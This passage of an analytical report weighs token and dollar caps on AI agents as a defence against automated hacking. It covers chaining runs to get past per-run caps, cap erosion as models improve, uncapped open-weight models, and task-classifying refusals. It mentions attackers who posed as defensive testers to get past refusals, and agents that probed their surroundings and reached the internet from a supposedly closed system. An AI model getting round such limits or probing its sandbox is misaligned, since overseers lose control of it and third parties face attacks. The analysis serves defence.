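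A cap on a whole organisation would have to be larger still, because Bun's 79 billion tokens came from one project in one company. Any cap that allowed a project of that size would also allow about a thousand median runs on Zero Energy.

The operator also has to decide whether cached tokens count. In TraceLab's sessions, about 95% of the tokens were text that the provider had cached from earlier calls. Leaving out cached tokens reduces the average session from 13 million tokens to about 0.6 million, and the median run on Zero Energy from 73 million to somewhere between 4 and 18 million. The run would then need 6 to 31 times as many tokens as the session, compared with about 6 times when the cap counts everything, so leaving them out might separate the two slightly better.

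*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, scalable products, sets separate limits on tokens and time, and gives each kind of token its own weight. A run stops when either allowance is used up. The token allowance covers the model calls that run the agent and any calls the agent itself makes to a model, so work it passes to another model still counts.

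### Long chains and work that divides

A cap on each run limits how much an agent can do without a break. It doesn't limit the total if another run can take over from saved work. Suppose a job needs W tokens of productive work, the cap is C, and each run first spends h tokens reading what earlier runs left behind. Each run then has C − h tokens for new work, which gives:

number of runs = W / (C − h)

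total tokens = W · C / (C − h)

Take a useful job of 1 billion tokens, where each run spends 1 million on reading. The runs are rounded up.

| Cap per run | Runs needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11 | 1.01 billion |
| 10 million | 112 | 1.11 billion |
| 2.5 million | 667 | 1.67 billion |
| 1 million | Impossible | – |

A cap of 10 million tokens per run, a hundredth of the job's size, makes this job only 11% more expensive. The formula assumes that the work can stop at any point. If one piece takes 30 million tokens and has to start over when interrupted, a cap of 10 million blocks the job no matter how many runs the user pays for. Whether a cap on each run blocks a job therefore depends on the largest piece that an agent has to do without interruption, which may be far smaller than the whole job.

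The arithmetic is the same for dangerous and useful work. Sumner organised the Bun rewrite into about 50 automated workflows, which averaged 1.6 billion tokens each. A cap of 100 million tokens would stop the average workflow if it counted all the workflow's agents together, but it would allow the average commit. The Last Ones needed 30 million tokens in unbroken runs, and nobody has published a measurement of the largest part of it that can't be split across runs. If that part is small, a cap on each run would protect much less than the caps table suggests.

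Several fresh attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt, and more so for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from splitting a budget among ten fresh attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks they tested. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems with ten attempts than with one at the same total budget, although this result comes from only 12 problems. A cap per run should therefore hold back newer models more than older ones on work that can't continue from a saved state.

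On problems with no final answer, by contrast, *When Agents Slow Down* found that results kept improving as the token budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million. The point at which one long run stopped beating separate attempts varied between agents and tasks. A cap set above that point would do little harm to the user's results.

A cap on the total would prevent agents from using saved work to get around the limit, because it restricts W directly. But it would also stop large useful projects first, since Bun's total is more than a thousand times that of a median takeover of Zero Energy.

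### How a fixed cap ages

A fixed cap allows more each year because newer models do more with the same number of tokens. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

AISI also estimated in February 2026 that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the 80% time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the same cap would allow tasks almost six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend predicted. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

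How quickly a cap becomes outdated depends partly on its unit. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by about two months, and its median run on Zero Energy needed a smaller budget in every unit.

| Unit of the cap | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About 130 million (estimate) | 73 million | 1.8 times |
| Money | $429 | $168 | 2.6 times |
| Running time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours | 2.8 times |

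A dollar cap blocks less when a model needs fewer tokens or when each token gets cheaper. Switching to another developer's model can have a much larger effect. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. A $5 cap would have stopped the average task with Opus 4.5, but would have covered about 18 runs of it with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

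How long a cap lasts depends on how far below the dangerous budget it starts. If the budget for a dangerous task is k times the cap and halves every d months, the cap stops working after:

T = d · log₂(k)

Suppose the budget needed for a dangerous task halves every six months, a rate chosen only for illustration. A cap set at a tenth of that budget would block the task for about 20 months, and one set at a third would block it for less than 10. A high ratio of dangerous to useful budgets therefore gives the operator more room to set a cap that allows useful tasks, and more time before the dangerous task fits under it.

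The operator can keep lowering the cap if useful work needs fewer tokens too, but it is uncertain whether token use will fall as fast for useful work as for hacking. There was no sign in the two Astra models that it was falling faster for hacking than for other work. But across older models, McFadyen and colleagues found that output tokens fell 3.4 times as steeply for hacking as for TerminalBench, and 6.5 times as steeply as for SWE-Bench Pro, on a logarithmic scale. If those rates are comparable, halving the tokens needed for hacking would correspond to a drop of only about 18% on TerminalBench and 10% on SWE-Bench Pro. Lowering the cap fast enough to keep blocking attacks would then block more and more useful work.

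Meanwhile, customers are giving agents larger jobs. An operator would face pressure to raise the cap just when it should be lowered because attacks are getting cheaper.

### Models that no developer can cap

AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones, which people can use only through the developer, by four to seven months in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks and about as well as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. The range results are weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. In its tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

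A newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since completed The Last Ones. AISI tested it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the range in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens and reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 came out in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, but its average was only slightly better than that of Opus 4.6, which is five months older.

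Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open-weight models lag more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in basic hacking knowledge. A less efficient model needs a larger budget, so a cap would hold it back more than it would a frontier model. But anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model without a cap. A company that rents out access to the model can limit its own customers, but not people running copies elsewhere.

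A cap that only closed developers apply can therefore delay an attacker by about four to seven months, if the cap works at all and open-weight models stay that far behind. Counting from September 2026, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps since Mythos Preview. Peter Haigh of the NCSC assumes a similar gap of four to six months in his 2027 forecast, according to Help Net Security.

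The delay helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. Other safeguards on closed models, such as refusals and account bans, could provide the same delay without limiting long useful work. Like a cap, they are easy to remove once the weights are public. The case for adding a cap is strongest for attacks that get past these other safeguards.

### Spending limits in use today

Since June 2026, GitHub has limited its Copilot plans with a monthly allowance of credits, each worth one cent. Input, output and cached tokens all use up credits at the model's published price. According to *The Agentic Bill Comes Due*, the $10 Pro plan includes $15 in credits, and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $70.

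An average session costs an estimated $2.50 to $15, so the Pro allowance covers one to six a month. The Pro+ allowance would cover GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, which cost $50, but less than half the cost of its median run. GitHub did not choose these amounts with attacks in mind. Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, explained that under the old system a quick question and a coding session of several hours had used up the same allowance, which the company could not sustain.

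The limits in AISI's testing software and in *Agent in a Bottle* serve research by controlling the cost of tests and making results comparable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) does not list a spending limit among the measures for protecting GPT-6 Astra against misuse, even though the company had just rated the model's hacking ability as critical, the threshold that requires its stronger safeguards.

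### Caps and safeguards that sort tasks by kind

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra try to separate dangerous work from useful work by the type of task, regardless of its size. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

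Such measures can stop a dangerous task that needs 4 million tokens and allow a useful one that needs a billion, which no budget cap can do. But they fail when a task's purpose is misjudged. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed presented their work as defensive testing. A cap applies regardless of purpose, so a convincing false explanation doesn't help an attacker exceed it.

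Sorting tasks by kind can also disrupt useful work. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security and some long-running agent tasks. Long projects might therefore be interrupted even without a cap.

Restricting permissions is often a better first choice than capping the budget. An agent that can't reach any outside machine can't copy itself to one, whatever its budget, and many coding jobs need only a set of files and a way to run tests. But permissions can have holes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet from a supposedly closed system. Since agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they ran, a cap can help by giving an agent less time to find a hole. *Agent in a Bottle* combines fixed budgets with a list of resources the agent may not use.

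Requiring human approval above a spending threshold would still allow large projects. The main difficulty is choosing the reviewer. Customers can easily check their own agents, which would help against an agent that has gone wrong or wasted money. But a customer who wants an attack to succeed would approve the spending, so stopping misuse requires the developer to do the reviewing.

Under the two lognormal spreads assumed earlier, between 6.6% and 7.8% of sessions would pass 20 million tokens. In the Copilot sample of 13 million sessions, the developer would have to review roughly 900,000 to 1 million, nearly all of them harmless. A threshold of 100 million tokens would reduce that to between 12,000 and 82,000, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would finish before anyone reviewed it. Automatic monitoring could select which sessions above 20 million tokens need human review, and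 the threshold would then only determine which sessions are checked first.
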